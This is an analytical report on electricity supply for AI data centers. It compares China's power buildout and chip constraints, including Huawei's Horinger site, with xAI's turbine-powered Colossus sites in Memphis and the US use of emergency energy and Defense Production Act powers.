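China had power cuts in 2021 because it had enough power plants but too little fuel, much as Egypt did in 2023. It has since carried out the largest power buildout in history. In 2025 it added about 540 GW of capacity, equal to more than 40% of total US capacity. Most of that was solar and wind, which run well below full output, but the year's new plants could still supply an average of roughly 100 GW. China has enough power to run far more advanced chips than it has.

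### A shortage of coal

In about a month leading up to early October 2021, at least 20 of China's 30-odd provinces and regions rationed electricity or had blackouts. Households in the northeast lost power without warning, and the cuts affected an estimated 44% of the country's industrial activity, according to *How power shortages might ‘accelerate’ China’s climate action* (You, 2021).

China closed about 5,500 coal mines between 2016 and 2020, and then export orders surged after the first year of the pandemic. Coal became scarce and expensive. The state largely controlled electricity prices, so many power companies cut output to limit their losses. Some local governments made matters worse by cutting power to factories to meet targets for energy use.

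The government started with the mines, ordering closed ones to reopen from August on, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's Blackouts Break Power Cutoff Pledge*, though heavy rain then stopped work at 60 mines in Shanxi province. BOFIT (2021), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies, reported that the state planning agency released coal from reserves, relaxed limits on mine output and told mines to sign long-term contracts with power companies at less than the market price. On October 8 the State Council, China's cabinet, gave priority to household supply and coal transport, and ordered faster work on large wind and solar bases. A week later, new rules let the price of coal power move up to 20% above or below a baseline. The old limit on increases had been 10%. The new limit did not apply to heavy industry, which had to pay the market price.

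All the measures that could help that winter worked through existing plants. China commissioned only about 26 GW of coal capacity in 2021 and slightly more in 2022, the lowest annual totals since 2003, according to CREA's *China permits two new coal power plants per week in 2022* (2023). (CREA is the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, a research group based in Helsinki.)

### Coal plants three years later

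China rushed to approve new plants in 2022. In May the cabinet announced 10 billion yuan of investment in coal power, according to the Taipei Times (2023). That summer a drought cut hydropower in the southwest while a heat wave increased the use of air conditioning. Peak demand reached 1,290 GW, 230 GW more than two years earlier.

Chinese provinces approved 106 GW of coal plants in 2022, up from 23 GW in 2021. Guangdong approved ten large projects in six months, none of which were in the energy plan it published that March. An executive at Huadian, a state-owned power company, boasted of getting permits for a 4,000 MW plant in 63 days. California's emergency process issued permits in 21 days, but the plants were about a fiftieth of that size.

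In 2023 the provinces approved another 114 GW of coal plants, according to CREA and GEM (2024). (GEM is Global Energy Monitor, which tracks power plants worldwide.) Approvals in 2022 and 2023 totaled about 218 GW, roughly half of it approved by the start of 2023. China then commissioned 30.5 GW of coal plants in 2024, according to Rinnovabili, and 78 GW in 2025, according to Particle.news' *China's Coal Pipeline Grows Despite Record Renewable Build, Report Finds*. Together, these plants equal about half of the capacity approved in 2022 and 2023. If nearly all of them came from those approvals, the median plant took about three years from approval to operation. Some were older projects, so the median is probably a little higher.

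Others have matched or beaten three years. TVA started its first unit at Shawnee sooner, and Siemens finished all three of its Egyptian plants in about that time. China's advantage is the number of plants it can build at once. *Built for backup, contracted to run* (Qin and Shearer, 2026) reports that China had about 204 GW of coal capacity under construction in mid-2026. That is 14 times the capacity of the Egyptian program.

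The new coal plants came online long after the shortage that prompted them. In the first half of 2026, China opened coal plants at the fastest rate in ten years, while the average plant ran fewer hours than in any first half since 2021.

### Capacity and output

The solar and wind figures in the table come from China's National Energy Administration (NEA). CREA and GEM counted the coal plants.

| Year | Solar added (GW) | Wind added (GW) | Coal commissioned (GW) | Average output of the three (GW, estimated) |
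|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 55 | 48 | 26 | 30 |
| 2022 | 87 | 38 | 28 | 33 |
| 2023 | 217 | 76 | 50 | 69 |
| 2024 | 278 | 80 | 31 | 69 |
| 2025 | 315 | 119 | 78 | 104 |
| 2026, to October | 130 | 70 | 30 (to June) | 47 |

The last column multiplies each source's capacity by a capacity factor of 13% for solar, 23% for wind and 46% for coal. The coal factor is Qin and Shearer's average of 1,998 hours of full output in the first half of 2026, divided by the 4,344 hours in that period. The solar and wind factors are assumptions. They imply that solar and wind produced about 2,350 TWh in 2025, which fits the 22% share of national output in Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026).

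By this measure, a gigawatt of new coal capacity produces as much electricity as 3.5 GW of solar panels. The gap would be wider in an emergency, because coal plants can run more hours if their operators buy more fuel, while solar panels already produce all they can when the sun is out.

Electricity use grew more slowly than one might expect from the table, rising 5% in 2025 to 10,368 TWh, according to S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026). The increase averages 56 GW, about a ninth of what the United States generates. The plants added that year could produce nearly twice the increase, but many opened late in the year, some solar and wind output was wasted, and older coal plants ran less.

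China's National Bureau of Statistics reports even lower growth in generation, at 2.2% for 2025. The bureau counts only larger producers, so it misses most rooftop solar. By the same measure, generation grew 1.8% in the first ten months of 2026, according to Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet.

China had 3,890 GW of generating capacity at the end of 2025, 16% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Solar leads growth in China's power generation capacity* (2026). By the end of October 2026 it had 4,160 GW. Growth is still rapid but has slowed, almost entirely because solar capacity is growing more slowly.

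### Solar before and after a deadline

Solar and wind projects finished by the end of May 2025 could sell much of their output at a fixed price. Later projects had to sell at market prices, with any further support decided mostly by auction. Developers hurried to beat the deadline. They added 212 GW of solar in the first half of 2025, according to Carbon Brief, and about 103 GW in the second.

The drop continued into 2026. NEA totals imply that China added about 130 GW of solar between January and October, half as much as in the same months of 2025. Wind additions hardly changed.

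The record for 2025 therefore includes projects that developers would otherwise have finished later. Solar additions averaged about 240 GW a year over the 22 months to October 2026, less than in 2024. The first half of 2025 is still good evidence of how fast Chinese factories and crews can work to meet a deadline. The panels they installed in those six months would produce about 28 GW on average, half of what all the world's AI chips now need, but they would produce nothing at night.

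### Banks, builders and factories

Chinese power companies rarely have trouble financing new plants, whereas in California in 2001 developers had permits but banks would not lend. In 2022 China's coal plants were losing money, and their owners had little interest in building more. According to CREA, central and provincial officials encouraged or ordered the companies to start anyway and made sure that financing was available. The companies built unprofitable plants because they did not want to lose market share.

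Mining companies had their own reason to pay for new plants, which would burn their coal. Coal-sector companies backed more than three-quarters of the coal plants provinces approved in 2024, according to Rinnovabili. The state also guarantees some of the plants' income. From 2026, an eligible plant receives at least 165 yuan a year for each kilowatt of capacity, whether or not it runs. The payment is similar to the demand charge the Atomic Energy Commission paid its utilities. Coal generators must also sign annual contracts for 60% to 70% of the previous year's output.

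China's builders have had steady work. Even during the shortage of October 2021, when commissioning was near its low point, developers had 97 GW of coal capacity under construction, so crews and suppliers were already active. Chinese factories also make turbines, transformers and solar panels at large scale, whereas American utilities import much of their grid equipment. In a mobilization, China could put its own projects first without asking foreign manufacturers for priority.

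Local governments assign the land, and since about 2014 provinces have been able to approve coal plants themselves. China has also kept building transmission lines, which take a decade to permit in the United States. Ding, Sun and Yang (2026) report for state television that China added 47,529 km of lines at 220 kilovolts and above in 2025, 41% more than the year before. Grid investment came to 640 billion yuan.

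The same arrangements lead to overbuilding. Provinces approved 233 GW of coal plants in 2014 and 2015, soon after they gained the authority to approve them. Beijing then suspended approvals and told 15 provinces to delay construction. In the first half of 2026, provinces approved only 8.6 GW, after the central government called for tighter control. A wartime planner would accept some waste in return for speed, but China's system also overbuilds in peacetime.

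Much of the surplus is in the west. Qin and Shearer estimate that China wasted 360 TWh of wind and solar power in the first half of 2026, an average of 83 GW. That is more than the demand of all the world's AI chips, and more than the growth in China's own electricity use over the same period. Their estimate includes waste that official reports omit, so it is less certain than the capacity figures. Part of the cause is a lack of transmission lines and batteries. Coal plants also keep running because they have contracts to fulfill and are expensive to shut down and restart.

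### Sending data centers to the power

Western provinces have the surplus electricity, but most users of computing are in the east. Moving data is cheaper than moving electricity, so since 2022 the government has directed new data centers to eight hubs under a program called East Data, West Computing. Beijing Review's *How a remote steppe in Inner Mongolia became the beating heart* (2026) describes the westward move of computing as a national strategy. Grids in Inner Mongolia and four other western provinces waste between 15% and 30% of their wind and solar power, compared with less than 3% in four large eastern and southern provinces.

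A 2024 government plan required new data centers in the hubs to get more than 80% of their electricity from renewable sources. Operators can meet this requirement over a year by buying certificates, but the chips also run at night and on calm days, when much of their power comes from coal, which still supplied half of China's electricity in early 2026.

Inner Mongolia has gained the most from the policy. Its computing capacity nearly quadrupled in less than two years, to 363,000 petaflops in August 2026, according to Xinhua's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026). A petaflop is about the speed of one H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. The region therefore had about 363,000 H100-equivalents, a third of what Colossus 2 has, if officials counted 16-bit operations, or half as many if they counted 8-bit operations.

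The wind turbine maker Envision has finished what it calls the world's largest single-unit AI computing facility in the city of Ulanqab, according to China Daily's *Ulaanqab seen as hub for mega AI data centers* (2026). The AI company DeepSeek plans a site in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 chips from Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer, according to people familiar with the project cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026).

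### Huawei's data center at Horinger

Huawei's own site at Horinger, near the regional capital Hohhot, is one of the largest AI data centers in China. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, by Cottier and Bye (2026) for Epoch AI, estimates that it has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest.

Cottier and Bye started from satellite images. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the number and size of the cooling units on a roof indicate how much power the building can handle. Four buildings had dense cooling, enough for 286 MW of computing equipment, and moving fans and water vapor showed that three of them were running. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate which chips would have been available to fill each building, and arrived at about 105,000 of its Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. A 910C does about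 76% as much computing as an H100, so the total is equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The estimate ranges from 36,000 to 141,000, and even the upper end is an eighth of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the construction:

| Date | Stage | Computing equipment running (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Land clearing begins | 0 | 0 |
| June 2025 | First building running | 42 | 19,000 |
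| May 2026 | Second building running | 87 | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Third building running | 170 | 81,000 |
| December 2026 | Fourth building (projected) | 216 | 104,000 |
| February 2028 | Fifth building (projected) | 351 | 141,000 |

The first building took 20 months from bare land, and the images show that villages were cleared for the site. American developers can build a gigawatt in about that time, so Horinger is slow for its size. A power shortage cannot explain the slow pace, because the region wastes so much power. A chip shortage might, or Huawei may have had less use for a bigger site.

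Colossus 2 has 14 times as much computing capacity as the site because it has 5.6 times as much power for its computing equipment and its chips do about 2.5 times as much computing per megawatt. More electricity could close the gap in power, if Huawei had the chips to use it. The gap in computing per megawatt may widen, because the fifth building would add 135 MW but only 37,000 H100-equivalents, which is less per megawatt than the site has now.

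### Ample power and scarce chips

Running all of China's AI chips would take power equal to less than 1% of the country's average electricity use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the stock at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, roughly an eighth of the world's total, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. At Horinger's efficiency, and with Epoch AI's factor of 1.4 for cooling and losses on a hot day, all of them would need about 8 GW. China uses almost 1,200 GW on average.

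These numbers may mean that China could overtake the United States quickly once it has better chips. Power plants and transmission lines take years to build, and China already has them. It could also run its plants harder, as the United States did in the Second World War. Raising the coal fleet's capacity factor from 46% to 56% would supply another 126 GW on average, although existing customers would still need most of those plants on the hottest evenings. Cheap power also makes inefficient chips more tolerable, since a site can use two or three times as much electricity for the same computation.

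The opposing view is that spare power is of little use until the chips arrive, and Epoch AI expects the wait to be long. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, very fast memory mounted next to the processor, and American export controls keep most of it out of China. Epoch AI expects NVIDIA to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. In 2028 NVIDIA would also get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte, so its output would be about 100 times Huawei's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory that year, it would reach only 11% of NVIDIA's output. Huawei hopes to catch up by stacking circuits in layers, but its first AI chip of that type is not due until 2030.

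Software for Chinese chips also has more bugs and poorer documentation than NVIDIA's, and Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips where they can get them. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimates that even if Huawei made four million chips in 2027, which the Council considers very aggressive, Huawei would have about 2% of NVIDIA's computing output.

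These views are mostly about different years, so they conflict less than they seem to. Through 2028 the evidence favors the second, since China could double its spare power without gaining much computing. After 2030, which view holds depends on whether Chinese factories can make enough memory and efficient processors, and forecasts that far out are much weaker. A change in export policy could make the first view true years earlier, since China would then need neither new chip factories nor new power plants. With chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2, the 170 MW now running at Horinger would support about 200,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000.

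## The Colossus data centers in Memphis, 2024–2026

Unlike China, which has spare power but too few chips, xAI had chips but too little power in 2024, when it wanted to open a data center in Memphis, Tennessee. Utilities expected to take years to supply it, so xAI generated its own power. Its first data center started running in four months, and its second had close to 1 GW of computing equipment 15 months after site work began. To go that fast, xAI ran dozens of gas turbines without air permits, and a federal judge has since rejected its argument that they were exempt.

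### From an empty factory to 946 MW

xAI put its first site, Colossus 1, in a former Electrolux factory. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for the company's 2026 share sale, gives 122 days for bringing about 100,000 H100s online, with a power demand of about 130 MW. SpaceX puts the industry benchmark for a 100 MW data center on undeveloped land at about two years. The next 100,000 H100-equivalents took longer than the first. Epoch AI dates the start of operation to early September 2024 and the doubling to mid-February 2025, five and a half months later.

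Colossus 2 also started from an existing building, with about a million square feet of floor space. Epoch AI has reconstructed its growth from satellite images and company filings:

| Date | Stage | Computing equipment running (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Land clearing begins beside the building | 0 | 0 |
| October 2025 | First group of chips | 239 | 278,000 |
| April 2026 | Second group | 490 | 556,000 |
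| June 2026 | Third group | 946 | 1,112,000 |
| February 2027 | Third building (projected) | 1,531 | 1,824,000 |

SpaceX reports much shorter times of 91 days for the first group and 64 for the second. If the 91 days ended on Epoch AI's October date, they started in late July 2025, almost five months after land clearing began. The second group was running about 170 days after the first, so the 64 days can cover only part of the work. A planner should use the longer count, as with Siemens' plants in Egypt. Measured from land clearing, the first 239 MW took nearly eight months.

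In January 2026 Musk called Colossus 2 the world's first gigawatt training cluster and promised 1.5 GW by April, but 3dtested, a technology site, reported that satellite images showed only 350 MW of cooling. Epoch AI now expects Colossus 2 to reach 1.5 GW in February 2027, ten months after Musk's date.

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and made it part of an AI division called SpaceXAI, which now owns both sites. Anthropic rents capacity at both for $1.25 billion a month, under an agreement that runs to May 2029 but that either side can end with 90 days' notice, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*. (Cleanview is a firm that tracks energy projects.)

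### Turbines first, grid later

At Colossus 1, xAI began with mobile gas generators from the rental company VoltaGrid and then added turbines, as many as 35 at the peak. By May 2025 the site was also getting 150 MW from the local utility. Based on satellite images, Cleanview believes grid supply has since risen to 300 MW. xAI has removed the temporary turbines and kept 12 others, with a combined capacity of about 198 MW.

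Colossus 2 had no utility power for its first year of operation. In July 2025 an xAI subsidiary bought the site of a former power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line, and the first three turbines arrived on August 1, according to the *Complaint* (2026) in a lawsuit over the turbines by the NAACP, a civil rights organization. The site had 18 turbines that fall, with a capacity of 400 MW, and 27 by January. By July 2026 it had 69, with a capacity of 1,775 MW, according to Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*. With Epoch AI's default factor of 1.4 for cooling and losses, 946 MW of computing equipment needs about 1.3 GW on a hot day. xAI therefore had about a third more capacity than it needed, near the low end of the IEA's range for sites without a grid connection.

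Tesla's Megapack batteries cover the sudden swings in load that turbines cannot follow. Canary Media counted 720 of them at Colossus 2 in satellite images from July 2026, according to Novaknown's *AI’s Battery Backup Still Leaves Your Air With 69 Gas Turbines* (2026). The batteries could also let the campus disconnect from the grid for four hours when the utility is short of power.

On November 29, 2026, Musk said that SpaceX was connecting Colossus 2 to the Tennessee Valley Authority's grid at 500 kilovolts, for almost 1 GW of additional power (Faisal, 2026, *SpaceX's Colossus 2 Is Plugging Into the TVA Grid*). Two days later, the Nashville Focal's *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026) reported that the site was connected. TVA would then be supplying nearly four times as much power as Oak Ridge used at its wartime peak. Mississippi has issued a permit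 for 41 permanent turbines at Southaven, with about 1.2 GW of capacity. Together, the turbines and the grid connection would roughly cover the site's needs at 1.5 GW of computing equipment, with little in reserve.

The grid connection came 21 months after land clearing began, which is quick by American standards, but the temporary turbines let xAI start 13 months earlier. By Epoch AI's figures, the site averaged more than 570 MW of computing equipment over those 13 months. At 40% utilization, its chips could have performed about 9 × 10²⁷ operations, enough for some 90 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

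### Choosing a generator

A small gas turbine burns fuel to spin a shaft, much as a jet engine does, and lets the hot exhaust escape. The temporary units at Southaven average 26 MW, and many arrived on trailers. Gas engines use pistons, like truck engines. Fuel cells convert gas to electricity chemically, without burning it, so they emit very little smog-forming pollution. The largest option is a combined-cycle plant like those Egypt built.

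The figures below are rough ranges for American buyers, and the shortage of turbines has made both waits and prices hard to pin down.

| Type | Size of a unit | Wait | Efficiency | Cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small or mobile turbine | 5–50 MW | Weeks to months if rented from stock, 1–3 years if new | 33–40% | $1,000–2,000 |
| Gas engine | 2–20 MW | Months if rented, 1–2 years if new | 40–48% | $1,000–2,000 |
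| Fuel cell | About 0.3 MW, installed in groups | Several months to a year | 45–60% | $3,000–5,000 |
| Combined-cycle plant | 400–1,200 MW | 4–7 years | 55–62% | $2,000–3,000 |

Wasted fuel costs an AI company little compared with what it earns. A site that runs 1 GW for a year at 36% efficiency burns two-thirds more gas than one at 60%. At $4 per million British thermal units, the extra gas costs about $130 million. Gaffney cites a Cleanview estimate that AI data centers earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, or at least $10 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, starting a week sooner earns more than the extra gas costs in a year.

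xAI is moving to larger machines as it grows. It has ordered five turbines from the South Korean manufacturer Doosan Enerbility with a combined capacity of 1.9 GW, or 380 MW each, about the size of the gas turbines in Egypt.

### The dispute over air permits

In Tennessee, xAI had a permit for 15 turbines at Colossus 1, fewer than half the number that aerial photographs showed there at the peak. Opponents appealed, and in December 2025 the county's air pollution board voted six to one to dismiss the appeal as moot, according to an anonymous chronology, *Wiki/Primary documents*.

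In Mississippi, xAI asked the state's environmental regulator in advance whether its turbines needed a permit. The regulator replied in July 2025 that they did not, as long as each stayed on its trailer and left within 12 months. The NAACP sued in April 2026, arguing that the state had no authority to grant such an exemption. Under the federal rules it cites, a turbine is stationary if it does not propel itself while working, even if it sits on a vehicle. The NAACP also points to the concrete pads, transformers and gas lines that xAI had installed.

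The NAACP estimates that the first 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the level at which a new source needs a major permit. It also estimates 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde, a carcinogen. These figures are calculated rather than measured, and actual emissions depend on how hard the turbines run. A thermal image from October 2025 showed at least nine of the 18 turbines then on site running, but the fleet later grew to 69. Only some of the first 27 turbines had catalytic controls, and the NAACP says the best controls could cut nitrogen oxides from the others by 90% or more.

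The nearest homes are half a mile away and an elementary school is a mile away, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* by Earthjustice, an environmental law group that represents the NAACP. Residents have filed a separate class action over noise that they say disrupts their sleep and lowers their home values (Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026)). Gaffney found that a $7 million sound wall has done little to help.

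In May the NAACP asked for an emergency order to stop the turbines, and xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them. The Justice Department sided with xAI in June. A Pentagon official swore that xAI's Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work. Mississippi's governor also asked the court to dismiss the case. On October 19, Judge Debra Brown let the federal government join the lawsuit but ruled that it could not end the case on its own, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026).

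On October 30, the judge also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that she ruled that the plant was not a mobile source and that the state regulator's opinion did not bind the court. She has not yet decided whether xAI owes penalties. The company had already agreed with the regulator to remove all 69 temporary turbines by 2027, according to *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027* (Nguyen, 2026).

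The lawsuit came too late to slow the project much. By the October 30 ruling, the first turbines had been on site for 15 months and the grid connection was a month away. The possible fines are also small for a site this valuable. The maximum is $124,426 a day per violation, while Anthropic's rent for both sites averages about $41 million a day. Even if the court counted every turbine as a separate violation, the fines would be about a fifth of the rent. An order to shut down the turbines would have cost xAI far more, and it is the main legal risk for anyone who copies the method. A friendly state regulator cannot waive a federal law the way California's governor could suspend a state law in 2001, though the federal government might be able to do so under its emergency powers.

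### Building times elsewhere

Epoch AI measures a site's building time from the first visible land clearing or construction until total power, including cooling, reaches 1 GW. If total power is 1.4 times the power of the computing equipment, Colossus 2 needed about 710 MW of computing equipment to reach 1 GW. It passed that level between April and June 2026, 13 to 16 months after land clearing began.

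OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, took longer to reach 1 GW. Its developer, Crusoe, began construction in June 2024. Epoch AI estimates that by November 2026, 29 months later, the site had 824 MW of computing equipment, or roughly 1.0 to 1.15 GW in total. Amazon announced its site in New Carlisle, Indiana, in April 2024, and 14 months later it had about 300,000 H100-equivalents. By November 2026, 31 months after the announcement, it had 1,037 MW of computing equipment, or about 1.2 GW in total. Both sites may have reached 1 GW well before November 2026.

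The first gigawatt therefore usually takes about two years, and at best a little over one. Achieving the best time depends on already having a building. xAI's third building at Colossus 2 had half a roof in June 2026, and Epoch AI does not expect it to be ready until February 2027.

A state that rented turbines and took over suitable buildings could probably have its first 100 to 250 MW at a site running within four to eight months. A full gigawatt would take at least a year. Growth at Colossus 2 was uneven. xAI added 456 MW in the ten weeks to mid-June 2026, but Epoch AI's estimate for November was no higher than the mid-June level. Chips go in quickly once a hall has power and cooling, so a planner should expect sudden increases separated by months of construction.

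### If everyone rents turbines

xAI's methods need equipment that few companies can have at the same time. Its main rental partner, Solaris Energy Infrastructure, has committed about 1,140 MW to it, which is 67% of the company's order book. The whole order book is thus about 1.7 GW, not enough for two sites like Colossus 2. At Southaven's ratio of turbines to load, 10 GW of data centers would need more than 500 turbines of the same average size. Some could move from site to site, as xAI's will when they leave Southaven, but moving them adds no capacity.

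SpaceX is trying to repeat its method on a much larger scale. Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel (2026) report in *Elon Is Doing It Again* that it has 3.6 GW under construction and plans about 13 GW in 2027. They consider the plan possible and have identified more than 9 GW of capacity for it. Musk's record on dates and the power supply are both reasons for doubt. The temporary and permanent turbines at Southaven, the Doosan order, the TVA connection and all of Colossus 1's power come to about 6.4 GW, less than half the target, and the existing sites already use much of that. SpaceX may have other sources it has not made public. It also agreed in April to buy about $2 billion of mobile turbines, some of which may already be at Southaven.

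A government could give its own projects priority for such machines, but it could not give every developer priority. It could also use more sites like those xAI chose, since the country has many retired power plants with land and transmission lines. It could install whatever generators are available first and replace them as larger turbines and grid connections arrive. The supply of turbines would limit how many sites could start this way in the first year or two.

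## The American energy emergency since January 2025

The United States has been under a declared energy emergency since January 2025, and its government already has many of the legal powers that a mobilization for AI would need. The government has used these powers mainly to keep about 4.9 GW of old power plants available. It has also committed roughly $600 million to energy projects under the Defense Production Act (DPA), but this has added almost no new generating capacity. When regional grids ran short of power in 2026, the Energy Department authorized their operators to move data centers onto backup generators.

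### The declaration, environmental review and federal land

President Trump declared a national energy emergency on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The Federal Register's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026) repeats his justification that inadequate energy production, transportation and infrastructure threatened the economy, national security and foreign policy. AI was one reason for the policy, and an April 2025 order on the power grid attributed the surge in electricity demand partly to AI data centers.

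A declaration of this kind activates powers that Congress has written into other laws. By itself, it provides no money and waives no permits. This one defined energy to include fossil fuels, uranium, hydropower, biofuels and geothermal heat, but not wind or solar power.

In April 2025 the Interior Department used the emergency to shorten environmental reviews, allowing 14 days for a brief assessment and 28 days for a full impact statement, which normally takes a year or more. The shorter deadlines help projects that need federal approval, such as pipelines and power lines across federal land, but do little for a data center that runs its own gas turbines on private land, because it rarely needs a federal impact statement. It mainly needs an air pollution permit, which a state or local agency usually issues under federal law. xAI's legal trouble at its Colossus sites was over air permits,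 so faster federal reviews would not have prevented it.

Developers who lease federal land don't have to spend time assembling a private site, and they can often avoid local zoning. In July 2025 the president told agencies to open suitable land to large data centers, and the Energy Department chose four of its own sites: Savannah River, the Idaho National Laboratory, and the former enrichment sites at Oak Ridge and Paducah. A new data center there still needs generators or a grid connection, and the department's target for operation was as late as the end of 2027. The three largest AI sites as of November 2026 are all on private land.

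### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act (DPA) dates from the Korean War. Title I lets the president require companies to accept certain orders and fill them first, much as wartime priority ratings did. It also lets him allocate materials and facilities. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), he must first find that a material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet defense needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market.

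Title I also covers equipment and services that increase the domestic energy supply. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump’s DPA Play* notes that the government could make manufacturers serve American customers before foreign ones. In January 2001, during California's electricity crisis, Presidents Clinton and Bush used Title I of the DPA to make suppliers keep selling natural gas to a utility close to bankruptcy.

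The DPA no longer allows the government to seize property. The original act let the president requisition equipment, as the Treasury had done with the Long Beach turbines in 1942, but Congress let that power expire in 1953.

Unlike priority orders, Title III can increase production, because it lets the government make loans, guarantee private loans, buy products and promise to buy them later. A purchase commitment could give a transformer maker the same kind of security the Atomic Energy Commission gave its power companies. But Title III depends on money from Congress, and one of its main provisions, section 303, requires an act of Congress before the government spends more than $50 million on a single industrial shortfall. The president can waive this requirement in an emergency.

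The DPA is in force until December 11, 2026. Congress has to renew it regularly, and it lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The latest extension is one sentence in a stopgap spending bill (Congressional Record, 2026), which the president signed in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Companies that might invest because of DPA support have reason to hesitate when the law is always a few months from expiring.

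A House bill would renew the DPA until September 2031, and a committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026. *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Davidson, 2026) would attach it to the annual defense bill. The House bill would limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. This would hardly restrain a president who wanted to mobilize for AI, since the president could declare a national emergency.

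### Orders to keep old plants open

The Energy Department has relied most on section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act of 1935. POWER's *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders* (2026) explains that the section lets the energy secretary direct the operation of the power system in wartime, after a sudden rise in demand, or during a shortage of generation or transmission. Since 2015, these orders have been able to override environmental permits, but the secretary has to renew them every 90 days. The section also covers temporary connections, so he could probably order a utility to connect a data center, but it does not let him build or pay for a power plant.

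Between 2000 and June 2025, the department used this authority in response to 20 events, more than half of them storms or other extreme weather. In May 2025, the department began using it to stop power plants from retiring.

| Plant | Fuel | Capacity (MW) | Under orders since |
|---|---|---|---|
| J.H. Campbell, Michigan | Coal | 1,560 | May 2025 |
| Eddystone 3 and 4, Pennsylvania | Gas and oil | 760 | May 2025 |
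| Centralia 2, Washington | Coal | 730 | December 2025 |
| Schahfer 17 and 18, Indiana | Coal | 847 | December 2025 |
| Culley 2, Indiana | Coal | 103 | December 2025 |
| Craig 1, Colorado | Coal | 446 | December 2025 |
| Stanton 1, Florida | Coal | About 450 | June 2026 |

All seven plants were still under orders in mid-November 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026). Campbell was on its seventh consecutive order, which runs to February 12, 2027, more than 20 months after its planned closing date.

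The plants have produced much less power than their capacity suggests. Feaster (2026), in *Cost of coal plant emergency orders already more than $300 million*, found that the coal they burned because of the orders was less than 1% of the 350 million tons American power plants used in the same period. Nearly all of it was burned at Campbell. At about 1.8 megawatt-hours per ton, the coal units generated less than 6.3 TWh, an average of under 1 GW. Some units could not run. A valve at Craig had failed 11 days before the department ordered the unit to stay available, and the owners needed three weeks after the order to repair it.

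Keeping a plant open costs much less than building one. The Sierra Club (2026), an environmental group that opposes the orders, used company filings to calculate that Campbell cost $290 million to run for 223 days in 2025 and earned $155 million. The net cost of $135 million is about $140 a year per kilowatt of capacity, whereas a new combined-cycle plant costs $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt and takes years to build. A state that needed power within months would therefore start with plants that were about to close. However, the number of such plants is limited, and their condition worsens as the closing date approaches. Douglas Jester, a former Michigan energy official, told CT Mirror that Campbell's owner had to bring back staff, arrange new coal deliveries and catch up on maintenance.

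The 90-day limit also makes the power hard to plan around. Erin Melly of the research firm Capstone told Utility Dive that the orders cite long-term shortages, while grid operators plan years ahead. Data center developers have the same problem, because a site takes about two years to build and then needs power for many years.

### Was there an emergency?

The orders for Campbell and Eddystone were unusual because the grid operators had not asked for them. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the Midwest, had approved Campbell's closure in 2022 after finding that it would not endanger reliability. PJM, which runs the grid in the mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest, had also approved Eddystone's closure. But it supported the order to keep the plant open because demand was growing while plants were retiring.

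The department had some independent evidence for its concern. A survey by MISO and its member states projected that the region would be 1.4 GW short of capacity in 2027 and 8.2 GW short in 2030. The Department of Energy's *Trump Administration Keeps Indiana Coal Plants Open to Ensure Grid Reliability* cites the department's own forecast that outages could become 100 times as common by 2030 if plants keep closing. Energy analysts cited in Canary Media's *Trump's push to keep coal plants running could cost consumers billions* object that this forecast leaves out hundreds of gigawatts of planned solar, battery and wind projects.

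The evidence for a shortage around 2030 is stronger than the evidence that the region needed Campbell in 2025. The department says the coal plants it kept open helped keep the grid running during Winter Storm Fern in early 2026. They may well have helped, but that does not show that customers would have lost power without them.

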